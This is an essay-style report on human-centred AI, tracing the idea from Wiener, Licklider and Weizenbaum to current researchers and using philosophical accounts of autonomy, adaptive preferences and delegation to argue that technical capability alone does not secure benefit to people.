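# Human-centred AI and the argument that capability without human agency is not enough

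## Background and the argument in outline

Human-centred AI is an approach to research and design that judges artificial intelligence by its effect on people's lives and their control over them, not by machine performance alone. Xu and Gao (2023), in *Enabling Human-Centered AI*, describe it as a design philosophy that aims to maximise the benefits of AI to people and avoid its adverse effects. It is also a moral position on what counts as a benefit, because it holds that a higher test score does not in itself do people any good.

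In this report, *technical capability* means what an AI system can do, as shown by tests and tasks. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use "capabilities" to mean what a person is actually able to do and be, which this report calls *real freedoms* to avoid confusion. *Autonomy* is a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are their own. The philosopher Carina Prunkl divides it into two parts. *Authenticity* concerns whether the beliefs and values are the person's own rather than the product of manipulation or distortion. *Human agency* concerns whether the person has meaningful options and can make and carry out choices among them. A person can lose one and keep the other. A voter misled by propaganda can still vote as she chooses, and a prisoner may know what he wants but be unable to do it. *Disempowerment* is a loss of a person's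 or group's ability to understand, judge and act according to their own values.

Other terms describe how people and machines divide work. *Automation* uses AI to do a task in a person's place, and *augmentation* uses it to extend what the person can do. *Delegation* means handing a task or decision to someone or something else while keeping the power to set its aim, check it and take it back. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools. The similarity between the terms "AI agent" and "human agency" is accidental, and widespread use of AI agents could increase or reduce human agency.

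### Early history

The concern is older than most of the technology. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues developed cybernetics, the science of feedback and control, while working on antiaircraft guns. Soon after the war, Wiener began to write and lecture about the social and ethical side of cybernetics, as Bynum relates in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*.

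Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have built. Checkers programs could already defeat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. Speed worried him most. He argued that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but by then it may have finished its task. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because his body does not tell him what position he is in. Similarly, a working off-switch does not help an operator who learns too late that he should have used it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that if machines are too fast to interrupt,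 people had better be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really want. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) raises the same worry about trading algorithms, which could destabilise a market before any trader can react, leaving traders with meaningless authority.

Wiener also saw a conflict in what people ask of their machines. He compared it to a slaveholder wanting a slave to be both intelligent, and therefore useful, and obedient, when "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". On this view, greater technical capability tends to reduce control, though Wiener was arguing by analogy and had no measurements to support the claim.

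Two months before Wiener's article appeared, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published a more hopeful account, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He also distinguished his partnership from a kind of automation already in use, in which human operators mainly did what engineers had failed to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped".

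Engineers gave the idea of extending people a more practical form. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a Stanford Research Institute report, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it for their own purposes and solve it. A better machine that left the person understanding less would not have met this definition. He illustrated it with an imaginary architect who designs a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" works out, for instance, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart treated the trained person and their tools, language and methods as one system, and he wanted to improve the whole of it.

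### Weizenbaum's objection

While Licklider and Engelbart mostly asked how people and computers could do more together, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, asked whether some things should not be handed over to computers at all. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and turning them into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly and deeply users became emotionally involved with such a simple program. By 1972 he was also worried about responsibility. He wrote that if no human being is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has a basis for challenging it.

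Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) contains the passage that matters most for the later argument, and Berry (2024) reproduces it at length in *Judging Computation*. Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that they may even reach correct ones in some cases. He argued that people ought not to give them such tasks, because they would always reach their results on grounds that no human being should accept. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, explains the underlying distinction between deciding, which is computation and can therefore be programmed, and choosing, which requires judgement.

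There is some tension in Weizenbaum's position. In the same passage he wrote that we do "not now" have any way of making computers wise, which suggests that better engineering might remove the obstacle. But elsewhere, in a line collected by Today in Science History, he held that however much intelligence computers attain, it must always be alien to genuine human problems. The permanent claim is much harder to establish than the provisional one, because it needs an account of judgement that no machine could ever satisfy.

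### The research programme and the machines of today

Human-centred AI took shape as a programme under that name around 2019 and 2020. Stanford University opened its Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019. The same year, Wei Xu, a human factors researcher, proposed a framework that put human needs, values, abilities and roles first in the design of AI, and called on specialists in human-computer interaction to act. Shneiderman (2020) followed in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* with a framework that treats human control and automation as separate dimensions, so that a designer can aim for a high level of both. Xu and Gao credit Shneiderman and Xu's own earlier work with the first systematic frameworks. They take encouragement from user-centred design, which began in the 1980s as a philosophy without a mature method and developed one as companies put it into practice. They also report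 that industry practice in human-centred AI still lags behind the concepts and that researchers continue to disagree about what the label covers.

The human-centred AI programme does not require AI to be weak. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, contrasts AI systems with older machines such as elevators and automated production lines, which follow fixed rules and wait for instructions. AI systems can learn, adapt to circumstances that nobody anticipated, and act on their own initiative, to degrees that vary with the system and the setting. Xu added that the technology of the time did not yet fully realise all of these features. AI systems in late 2026 come much closer to this description, and it is safer to state the argument as if they already fit it. Licklider took a similar approach in 1960. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the human brain in most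 of its functions, and limited his argument to the period before then, which he thought might last 10 years or 500.

### The argument in four premises

Different writers give the argument in different forms. Its core is this:

1. AI is beneficial only if it makes people's lives better.
2. Human agency is part of a good life, or a condition of one.
3. Gains in technical capability do not by themselves preserve or extend human agency.
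4. Capable AI systems sometimes reduce human agency.

Premises 1 to 3 support the conclusion that technical capability is not enough to make AI beneficial. Premises 2 and 4 support the conclusion that capable AI may be harmful.

The premises are different kinds of claims, and different evidence bears on them. Premise 1 sets the standard of evaluation, under which a benchmark score or a company's revenue does not count as a benefit in its own right. Premise 2 belongs to moral philosophy. Premise 3 is that capability does not guarantee agency, since two equally capable systems can leave their users with very different amounts of it. For example, a diagnostic model might show a doctor the findings behind its suggestion and let her weigh them, or the same model might issue a verdict that her hospital expects her to sign. Premise 4 is an empirical claim about what happens when people use these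 systems. Premise 3 could hold even if premise 4 were false, because careful designers, rather than capability itself, might have protected agency every time so far.

Short statements of the argument tend to hide a gap in its reasoning. If agency is a *condition* of a good life, so that no life is good without it, then a system that destroys a person's agency makes that life bad whatever else it provides. If agency is only one *part* of a good life, other goods can make up for its loss. A person who gives up some choices and gets ten more healthy years may well be better off. On this second reading, the argument needs the further, plausible assumption that at least some losses of agency are not outweighed by what people gain in exchange. Without it, premises 2 and 4 show only that capable AI can be harmful in one respect, not that it can be harmful on balance.

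Even with the gap closed, both conclusions are modest. Someone can call technical capability insufficient and still think that it is enormously useful, and even that most AI in use today does people good. The claim that capable AI *may* be harmful requires only some real cases, and it leaves open how common they are. Neither conclusion implies that a government should slow AI down or that a company should withdraw a product. They do imply that somebody has to examine the effect on agency separately, since a measurement of technical capability leaves it out.

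### A stronger claim

People often confuse these conclusions with a much stronger one, that no AI can be beneficial unless people stay in control of it. The modest argument is only that capability alone does not secure a benefit. The stronger claim is hard to believe as a general rule. If an AI system discovers a drug that cures a patient, she has plainly benefited, even if she had no say over the system and has never heard of it. To reach the stronger claim from the four premises, one would have to add that every benefit requires agency, and that people have agency only where they control the AI system in question. But elevator passengers exercise agency by choosing a floor, even though they do not control the motor.

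Some of the literature still leans towards the stronger claim. Xu writes that humans must be the ultimate decision-makers, with AI systems and older machines alike. This is a design requirement, and Xu does not infer that a system which breaks it benefits nobody, but a reader who uses it as the test of benefit is making the stronger claim. Shneiderman also writes of "ensuring human control" in his 2022 book, but he is more careful in his 2020 paper, where he asks designers to understand when full computer control is necessary and warns against excessive control by either humans or computers. Weizenbaum's prohibition was strict, but it covered only tasks that demand wisdom.

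The stronger claim is most defensible when restricted to certain systems. Wiener's reasoning supports it for machines that act quickly and irrevocably, because a mistaken purpose does its damage before anyone can correct it. The claim may also hold for a society as a whole, which could benefit from many systems that no individual controls and still have good reason to keep the power to change or withdraw them. Each version needs an argument beyond the four premises.

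### Two reasons for wanting human agency

One can want people to keep their agency because it produces better results or because it matters in itself, and these reasons correspond roughly to the two halves of premise 2. Those who see agency as a condition of a good life usually have results in mind, because people who choose for themselves know their own needs and can correct mistakes. Those who see it as part of a good life think running one's own affairs is worth something even if an adviser would have run them better.

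The early writers mostly argued for human control on the basis of its results, and improvements in machines affect their reasons differently. Licklider assigned judgement to people because they were better at it, and he wrote that they would set the goals "at least in the early years". That reason weakens as machines improve. Wiener's reason grows stronger, because a faster and more capable machine does more damage when its purpose is wrong, although it also becomes harder for a person to intervene in time. Weizenbaum's objection does not depend on results. He allowed that the computer's decision might be correct and still did not want a computer to make it.

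Human agency can be valued for its results or for its own sake. These views differ when a machine would make the better choice and nothing would go wrong afterwards, because only the second implies that the person has still lost something by not choosing. Human-centred researchers seldom have to decide between them, since their designs promise both better results and human agency. Shneiderman, for example, expects his to increase human performance dramatically while also supporting self-efficacy, mastery, creativity and responsibility. But if a system performs better without human involvement, a researcher who values agency only for its results has no reason to keep a person involved.

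## What "human-centred" means

Researchers can call their work human-centred even if they disagree about why human agency matters or aren't considering agency at all. Some use the label for a way of designing products, some for a set of ethical values, and some for AI that performs as well as a person.

An invented example helps distinguish these uses. A company gives its call-centre workers an AI tool that listens to each call and puts the next sentence to say on their screens. The developers tested early versions with the workers and changed the tool at their request. The screen shows a reason beside each sentence, such as "the customer has mentioned cancelling". Most workers like the tool because calls are shorter and angry customers calm down sooner. But they have to read out every sentence exactly as it appears and cannot switch the tool off.

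### How the field defines itself

Capel and Brereton reviewed the field in 2023 and found considerable ambiguity about what it means to frame, design and evaluate human-centred AI. They mapped peer-reviewed work that explicitly used the terms "human-centered artificial intelligence" or "human-centered machine learning", or some variation, and found several established clusters of research and two emerging areas, Interaction with AI and Ethical AI. Because they chose papers by these terms, the map covers what researchers call human-centred and omits work on the same problems under other names. They also proposed a new definition, but reviewers have since proposed others.

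A group of 26 experts tried instead to agree on what the field should achieve. Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues (2023), in *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges*, describe how they did it. In early 2021 the group answered an online questionnaire about the obstacles to human-centred AI and the research it needed. They sorted and ranked the answers, and at a closed one-day meeting that July they reduced them to six challenges. AI should:

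- aim at human well-being;
- be responsible;
- respect privacy;
- follow human-centred methods of design and evaluation;
- be subject to governance and oversight;
- respect people's cognitive processes when it interacts with them.

The group treats well-being as the purpose of human-centred AI. Its members, including Shneiderman and Xu, were volunteers the organisers found through professional networks, so this is a consensus among people who already favoured the approach.

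The call-centre tool could do quite well against this list. The company tested it with users, and could also delete recordings promptly and appoint an outside auditor. Well-being is harder to judge, because Ozmen Garibay and colleagues recognise two accounts of it. On the hedonic account, well-being consists of positive feelings and satisfaction with life, and the workers seem to have gained some. On the eudaimonic account, it consists of meaning, self-realisation and functioning fully as a person, and reading from a screen all day probably does little for that. The experts want AI to serve both, and they say that human-centred AI should assure human agency. But agency is not one of the six challenges, so a company could work through all six without asking what its workers are free to say.

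Testing a tool with its users also leaves out everyone else it affects. Torkamaan, Tahaei and colleagues distinguish between user-centric and human-centric perspectives on a system in *The Role of Human-Centered AI in User Modeling, Adaptation, and Personalization*. In the call centre, the worker is the user, but the tool may be steering the customer away from a refund.

### Guest's four senses

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, identifies four themes in how universities, companies and regulators use the label. The call-centre tool would be judged differently under each.

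Human-centred AI supports or enhances people's skills without displacing them or violating fundamental rights. Guest quotes researchers at IBM, who want systems that "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities" and that preserve human control. The call-centre tool fails this standard because workers no longer decide how to placate an angry customer.

Human-centred AI builds in human values, including explainability and transparency. The tool does well on explainability, because the worker can see why each sentence has come up. But she cannot act on the explanation, and still has to read the sentence even if she thinks the reason is a bad one.

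*Using human performance as the benchmark.* Researchers who use the label this way ask whether a system reaches human level. The tool passes if its sentences resolve as many complaints as the company's best workers used to.

Guest takes the theme of studying machines with psychological methods from a journal's call for papers, which asked whether researchers could adapt behavioural research techniques to the "psychology" of artificial neural networks. A psychologist could give the model behind the call-centre tool a personality test meant for people, but the result would have no bearing on whether the worker is better off.

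Supporting workers' skills can conflict with matching human performance. The closer a tool comes to matching a company's best worker, the less reason the company has to let any worker use her own judgement. Human-level performance is also a measure of technical capability, so a researcher who makes it the goal is pursuing what proponents of human-centred AI consider insufficient on its own.

Guest wants the field to reject benchmarks altogether. She holds that a match between a machine's output and a person's does not show that the two work in the same way, and that high scores, however many, do not provide a causal explanation. The human-centred argument does not depend on this view. People who make it can accept that a benchmark measures what a system can do and deny only that the score measures a benefit to anyone.

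### Vagueness and branding

Critics complain that the label is too vague to rule anything out. The definition in Stanford HAI's *What is Human-Centered AI?* gives them some support. It includes collaboration between people and machines, development "with empathy, ethics, and user experience in mind", and systems that are trustworthy, inclusive and aligned with societal goals. It is hard to imagine a company publicly rejecting these aims. Hardly anyone describes their own work as machine-centred either, so the approach can seem to oppose a position that nobody holds.

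If a label rules nothing out, a company can adopt it as a brand without changing what it does. *Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023) argues more specifically that talk of "empowerment" ignores questions of power, because it presents empowerment as a gift from above to users who have already lost the option to refuse. The call-centre workers had a say in how the tool looked, but nobody asked them whether they wanted it. Governments have their own version of the problem. According to *Human-centricity in AI governance*, policymakers took the idea from product design without working out how it should change. A product designer can interview users and give them what they need, but a government has to weigh the interests of people who disagree, many of whom will never use the system.

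Some researchers have responded with definitions that exclude some systems. Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) also complain that no clear definition exists, and in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* they list conditions that a system must meet. It must not harm the people around it or have goals that conflict with theirs. It must not be fully autonomous, and people must always be able to intervene, so the system needs a way to detect that they want to interrupt it. Its actions must also be directly relevant to the people around it. A system that decides on a mortgage meets this last condition, but one that controls a satellite's trajectory does not, even if television viewers depend on the satellite.

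Strict definitions like these answer the charge of vagueness, but they don't stop a company from using the label loosely. The straw-man charge can also be answered, because a company that always releases whichever model scores highest is putting technology first, whatever it calls itself. But Serafini and colleagues' conditions leave a gap, because "humans should always be allowed to intervene" does not specify which humans. A company can claim to comply if a supervisor can stop the call-centre tool, even though the worker is no freer than before.

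### Whose labour

Guest's own objection is that all AI is necessarily human-centred. She defines AI very broadly, as any relationship in which a machine appears to take over some part of human cognitive labour, so even an abacus can qualify. Every such system needs people to use it, and a modern one also needs people to program it, produce its data and correct its output, often for low pay and out of sight. The call-centre tool might have learned from recordings of the company's most skilled workers, in which case many of the sentences on the screen came from them. Guest thinks that calling some AI "human-centred" distracts from what a system does to this labour. She distinguishes enhancement, which is beneficial, from replacement, which is neutral, and displacement, which is harmful. The same device can belong to different categories depending on who uses it and how. An adult who already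 knows arithmetic loses little by using a calculator, but a child who uses one instead of learning to add is worse off.

The best reply to Guest is that depending on people is different from serving them. A coal mine depends on its miners even if its owner does not care whether they live. Researchers who call for human-centred AI are making a claim about what AI should be for, and Guest needs a standard of this kind to call one relationship beneficial and another harmful.

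Her examples also show that the classification depends on whose loss one counts. She classes the alarm clock as a neutral replacement for the knocker-upper, who woke people for work, although she notes that it automated every aspect of the job. She classes the digital computer as a harmful displacement of the people, many of them women, who had done calculations by hand. The alarm clock looks neutral if one considers the sleepers, who lost no skill, but much less so if one considers the knocker-uppers. Guest is right that people who use the label should say who is displaced, but her three categories do not determine who that is.

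### The lone user

*Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) examines how prominent writings in the field picture "the human" and finds five characteristics, which are universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. It contrasts this picture with the thought of Hannah Arendt, a twentieth-century political theorist, and with an understanding of human existence as essentially political. Of the five characteristics, individualism matters most in the call centre. Each worker may like the tool, but the workers as a group may still want a say in whether an employer can dictate every word they speak for eight hours a day. A user satisfaction survey would not reveal this because it covers only each worker's opinion of the tool, not of the policy.

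The literature is less individualistic than this suggests. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues want researchers to consider the human experience of AI "both individual and collective", and list governance among their six challenges. This is only a partial answer, since an auditor or regulator can oversee a system on people's behalf without involving them. On an Arendtian view, people lose something when others settle their common affairs for them, even if the others do it well.

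### A fixed idea of "the human"

Another objection draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued in *The Order of Things* that "man", as both the one who studies and the thing studied, is a recent invention that took shape around the end of the eighteenth century and may yet disappear. Critics who apply this to AI argue that calling some values more human than others requires an account of human nature. Such accounts have changed repeatedly, they say, and people have used them to declare others less than human. The critics consider the idea of the human even less stable in human-centred AI, because many of its supporters also want to merge human and machine intelligence. They also find it inconsistent to demand more human control as a cure for biased AI when the bias came from people.

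The point about bias is easier to answer because people can correct one another's biases. An auditor, for example, can find and correct a prejudice that a loan officer left in the data. The point about human nature counts against anyone who claims to know which values are truly human. It has much less force against a standard based on whether people can act on their own values, since each person can say what those values are. A follower of Foucault could correctly reply that the self-directing individual is itself a modern ideal with a history, but such an ideal can still be worth defending.

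### Animals and the environment

The EU's account of the human-centric approach, as Guest quotes it, is based on the "unique and inalienable moral status" of human beings. Critics see this as the same outlook that has damaged the climate and destroyed other species. They also find it odd that Shneiderman has called for a second Copernican revolution to put people at the centre of AI, since Copernicus is famous for moving humanity away from the centre.

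Supporters can reply that "human-centred" is meant to contrast with "technology-centred", not to exclude animals. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues list sustainable communities and a better environment among the goals AI should serve. But a healthy environment may be on that list only because people need one, and an animal's suffering matters whether or not people mind it. The objection does damage the argument's first premise, that AI is beneficial only if it makes people's lives better. A system that spared millions of farm animals from pain and left people's lives unchanged would surely have done some good. The premise should say that AI is beneficial *to people* only if it makes their lives better. With that change, the rest of the argument still holds, but its conclusions apply only to human benefit.

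### The sense the argument needs

The argument is about human agency, so "human-centred" has to mean that an AI system preserves or extends the agency of the people it affects. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman writes that the goal is to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency".

Other definitions of "human-centred" would undermine the argument or change its subject. If the term meant matching human performance, greater technical capability would make a system more human-centred by definition. If it meant pleasing users, the call-centre workers' contentment would be enough to make their tool human-centred. Defining it as explainability comes closer, because a person has to understand a suggestion before she can judge it, but she also has to be free to reject it.

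The tool does not meet the standard of agency for the workers, but a fairly small change would improve it. The company could let them edit or ignore the tool's sentences, or turn it off. A worker might still read out most of the sentences, but she would be choosing to delegate the wording and could take it back. Her manager would lose some power, because the original tool let him decide what every worker said. Anyone who applies the standard therefore has to say whose agency they mean.

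Other things besides agency matter in an AI system. A tool that leaked customers' card numbers would be bad even if workers could say whatever they liked. The experts' challenges on privacy and responsibility cover such failures.

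## What human agency is

The scripted tool left the call-centre workers' values intact but took away their agency, because they knew how they would have liked to speak to an angry customer and it stopped them from doing so. A different tool might damage their authenticity by letting them say whatever they liked while gradually convincing them that customers who ask for refunds are dishonest. Prunkl separates these harms because they call for different protection. A ban on manipulation does nothing for a worker who cannot switch a machine off, and an off-switch does little for someone whom the machine has already misled. She also finds that AI guidelines often include a commitment to protect "human autonomy" without specifying whether that refers to agency or authenticity.

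### Whose values they are

Prunkl's account of authenticity includes competency, meaning what a person needs to govern herself at all, such as minimal rationality, self-control, the capacity for self-reflection and adequate information. Someone with a high fever may lack competency. A clear-headed cult member may be competent and still have desires that are not really her own.

Everyone's desires come partly from their upbringing and surroundings, so philosophers disagree about which influences make a desire someone else's. On *procedural* accounts, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she relates to it, with no limit on what she may want. Harry Frankfurt discussed a drug addict who hates his craving, and wrote in a 1971 paper, quoted in course notes from Pomona College, that such a man can meaningfully say the force moving him is not his own. For Frankfurt, a desire is a person's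 own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly and wants it to be the one that moves her. Gerald Dworkin held a similar view. On the strictest versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), an addict who does not object to his addiction governs himself even if he could not resist the drug.

A manipulated person could pass this test, because a hypnotist could implant both a desire and the wholehearted endorsement of it. John Christman therefore added a condition about the desire's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that, in his view, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. The hypnotist's victim would presumably feel alienated from the implanted desire, so it would not count as authentic.

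Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife is harder for both philosophers. She wears what her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job, and forms hardly any interests of her own. She is entirely willing, so she passes Frankfurt's test. She may well pass Christman's too because, as Paul Benson pointed out, some norms are so deeply held that a person who learned their origins still would not object. *Substantive* accounts avoid this result by building values into the definition of autonomy. On some of these accounts, a desire for subservience cannot be autonomous whatever its history, while others require self-respect. Their critics reply that this confuses governing oneself with governing oneself well. It also means telling a woman who has thought hard about a restrictive religious life that her choice is not really hers.

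Prunkl counts Marina Oshana among the substantive theorists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes her separately because she places no limit on what an autonomous person may want. For Oshana, autonomy depends on whether a person has actual power over the important affairs of her life. By this test, a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison is autonomous, and a woman under Taliban rule is not, even if she endorses the rules. Oshana's view therefore mostly concerns what Prunkl calls agency.

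A procedural account of agency is practical for human-centred AI because a company does not have to judge which of its users' wishes are worthy, but its weakness is that people can learn to want less.

### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster used a fable to challenge the utilitarian idea that a society should aim to satisfy people's wants. A hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only wants count, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster called wants formed this way *adaptive preferences*.

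Fitting one's desires to the world is not always a failure. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* contrasts the fox with Stoics and Buddhists, who deliberately set out to want only what they can have. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that what matters is covert influence, meaning an explanation of the preference that the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly keep believing that the grapes are sour if he admitted that he believes it because they are out of reach. But someone who decides to stop wanting a promotion because wanting it makes her miserable can state her reason and keep her new attitude.

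Prunkl applies the idea to recommender systems, which choose the posts, songs and products that people see online. Nobody could search through everything on a large platform unaided, so users inevitably adapt somewhat to what the system shows them. Prunkl asks when this adaptation undermines autonomy. In one of her examples, a member of an ethnic minority in the United States constantly sees content that reflects white culture and beauty standards, and their tastes or self-image may change as a result. Prunkl argues that such a change would fail Christman's test because the selection of content distorts the person's reflection itself. Users usually cannot change the pattern of recommendations or see what it leaves out.

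The evidence supports part of this. In an experiment that Prunkl cites, people's ratings of videos shifted significantly with an algorithm's recommendations. This shows an influence on preferences, but not that people turn against what they cannot get. The fox dismissed grapes that he had seen but could not reach, whereas a user who never comes across Hungarian films has not decided that they are bad. She lacks information, so showing her a wider selection might be enough to help her, while the fox needs a way to reach the grapes. Colburn's account also suggests asking whether a taste that a recommender has formed would survive the user's finding out. Many people would go on listening to jazz after learning that an algorithm had taught them to like it.

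### Autonomy and other people

Early feminist writers distrusted the ideal of autonomy because it seemed to describe a self-made man who needed nobody. Later feminist writers kept the ideal but rejected that picture. They developed *relational* accounts, in which a person's autonomy depends on other people. The causal version of this claim is hard to deny because, as Jennifer Nedelsky argued, people learn to think for themselves from parents, teachers and friends. The stronger, constitutive version is that relations with others are part of what autonomy is.

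Benson describes an excitable and passionate woman whose husband, a physician, treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts him and medicine, so she comes to doubt her own judgement. She can reason as well as before, but Benson holds that she has lost autonomy because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does. Something similar could happen to a nurse whose hospital sides with a diagnostic system whenever she disagrees with it. After a year she may no longer trust herself enough to object, even though she still has the formal right to do so and nobody has manipulated her values.

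Catriona Mackenzie accommodates such cases by dividing autonomy into three parts. Self-governance roughly matches what Prunkl calls authenticity, and self-determination roughly matches what she calls agency. Self-authorisation means regarding oneself as entitled to decide, which depends partly on whether other people treat one that way. Prunkl mentions self-authorisation but leaves it out of her main division, though the nurse's case is a reason to consider it.

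### Options and the power to use them

Agency in Prunkl's sense depends on a person's circumstances as well as their mind. Following Mackenzie, Prunkl divides these circumstances into freedoms, such as being allowed to express a political opinion, and opportunities, which depend on money, law and institutions. A person's options also have to be worth having. Joseph Raz imagined a woman on a desert island with a wild animal that hunts her day and night. She constantly makes decisions, and may make them well, but they are all about staying alive, so Raz denied that she could be autonomous.

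Because agency depends so much on circumstances, the designer of an AI system controls only part of its effect on agency. Prunkl thinks that how people deploy AI affects agency more than how they build it, since people can use AI to widen access to healthcare or to make mass surveillance easier.

Agency also comes in degrees, and a person can have more of it in some respects than in others. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes it as a profile of capacities that includes having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning and learning. The description is meant to cover a very wide range of systems, including sponge larvae and robotic vacuum cleaners, but it is useful for people too. We can say that a person has handed over the planning of a task and kept the choice of goal, instead of asking only whether she has agency.

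### The feeling of being in control

Psychologists study the "sense of agency", which is a person's experience of causing something. This sense can be badly wrong. *Action and perception in social contexts* describes an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley in which two people moved a computer mouse together and either could stop the cursor. When participants heard the name of an object before the cursor stopped on it, they reported a high degree of agency over the stop even if the other person had made it. *The inevitable contrast*, a review of research on conscious and unconscious control of action, refers to scores of experiments in which people believed they had caused something they had not.

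A machine can produce the same mismatch. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) used electrical muscle stimulation to move people's bodies before they would have moved by themselves. This usually destroys the feeling of having acted. But Nishida and colleagues reported in a demonstration of the technique that when the current came 160 milliseconds after the visual signal to react, people reacted 80 milliseconds faster and kept a sense of agency. The people presumably meant to react anyway, so the machine took over little that mattered to them. When a task involves a decision, however, a machine that moves first may also make the choice. Felalaga and Lopes (2026) later built a device that waits until electrical activity in the muscle shows that the user has begun to act. They say that, unlike the earlier technique, it preserves agency even when the action involves a decision,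 because it does not override the user's intentions.

The feeling of agency can also be weak when things go well. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) cites Cornelio and colleagues' description of an experiment in which a high level of computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency even when it helped them reach their goals. These people may have been right to feel less agency, since the computer was doing more of the work. So the feeling is some evidence of agency, but a designer could strengthen it without giving people any more control, for example by adding a button that does nothing.

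Better measurement of the feeling would not solve this problem. Researchers can ask people about it, or they can use an indirect sign called *intentional binding*. In experiments described in *The psychology of volition*, people who press a button and hear a tone 250 milliseconds later perceive the two events as closer together than they were. If magnetic stimulation of the brain moves the finger instead, the events seem further apart. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, notes doubts about whether such indirect measures predict outcomes for users, and relies on a six-item questionnaire. Both methods measure an experience. Finding out whether a person was in control requires checking what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

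### Help, choice and contentment

A person can also get help without losing agency, such as by asking a librarian for a book, though people mistake agency for doing things unaided. The number of options a person has is a poor guide to their agency as well. A streaming service with 10,000 films offers more options than a ballot paper with two names, but most people would sooner give up the films. Any measure that counts possibilities without weighing them has the same problem, including what researchers call empowerment, a mathematical measure of how many distinguishable future states a person can bring about.

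Agency is different from satisfaction with the result, though the two are easy to confuse because people usually try to choose what will satisfy them. The Deferential Wife is content but has little power over her life, while someone who regrets the dish she ordered in a restaurant has still exercised her agency.

### Four hard cases

A blind man reads his letters with a screen reader, a program that turns the text on a screen into speech. He depends on it completely, yet it gives him agency, because he decides what to open and how to reply. Suppose he switches to an AI tool that summarises his letters, and a summary leaves out the deadline for appealing against a tax bill. He loses the chance to appeal without knowing he had it. He cannot read the letter himself, but he can ask a friend or another program to read it to him in full. A person can therefore keep control of a task without being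 able to do it alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that acting on someone else's advice can still be self-government, because the judgement that one should follow the advice is one's own. This fits a patient who tells her doctor "You decide" about which drug to use, after explaining that staying alert matters more to her than being free of pain. It fits much less well if she says the same words because she has come to believe, after a lifetime of deference, that her opinion does not count.

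In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney argue that a person can defer to someone else without losing her agency. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people act intentionally only if they know what they are doing and why, without having to observe themselves. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's whole plan, but he knows what the crew is trying to do and can rely on the captain for the rest. Zhang and Varshney argue that an AI system could not take the captain's place, because it has no consciousness and so can only simulate giving reasons.

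That conclusion is doubtful. If a system recommends a drug because it causes less drowsiness, and accurately explains this, the patient knows why she is taking it, whether or not the system is conscious. The doctor's real advantage is that the patient can hold him responsible for bad advice, which was Weizenbaum's concern in 1972.

Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action, so the passenger gives the destination and the taxi chooses how to get there. A driver following a navigation system keeps more control, since he can ignore any turn. But the system might send him past a restaurant that has paid for the traffic, so that the route serves the restaurant's aim as well as his. And if after ten years he can no longer find his way home without the system, he is free to switch it off only in theory.

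Finally, an AI assistant declines a dinner invitation for its owner without asking. It has correctly predicted that she would rather stay at home, and she is pleased when she finds out. The result is authentic in that it fits her values, but she did not choose it, and her later approval does not change that. If she had told the assistant to decline all weekday invitations, she would have delegated the task, and the same refusal would have carried out her decision. Vague instructions such as "look after my diary" fall between these two cases. Whether she loses anything that matters when the assistant acts without asking depends on the value of agency itself.

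### When delegation preserves agency

These cases suggest that a person keeps her agency when she delegates a task if she sets the aim, can understand what the other person or system did, and can take the task back without too much hardship.

Setting the aim includes setting limits and priorities, as the patient did when she put alertness before pain relief. "Organise my holidays" leaves an assistant far more to decide than "Book a flight to Lisbon for under £200", so someone who gives the broader instruction has more need to see what the assistant did and to be able to stop it.

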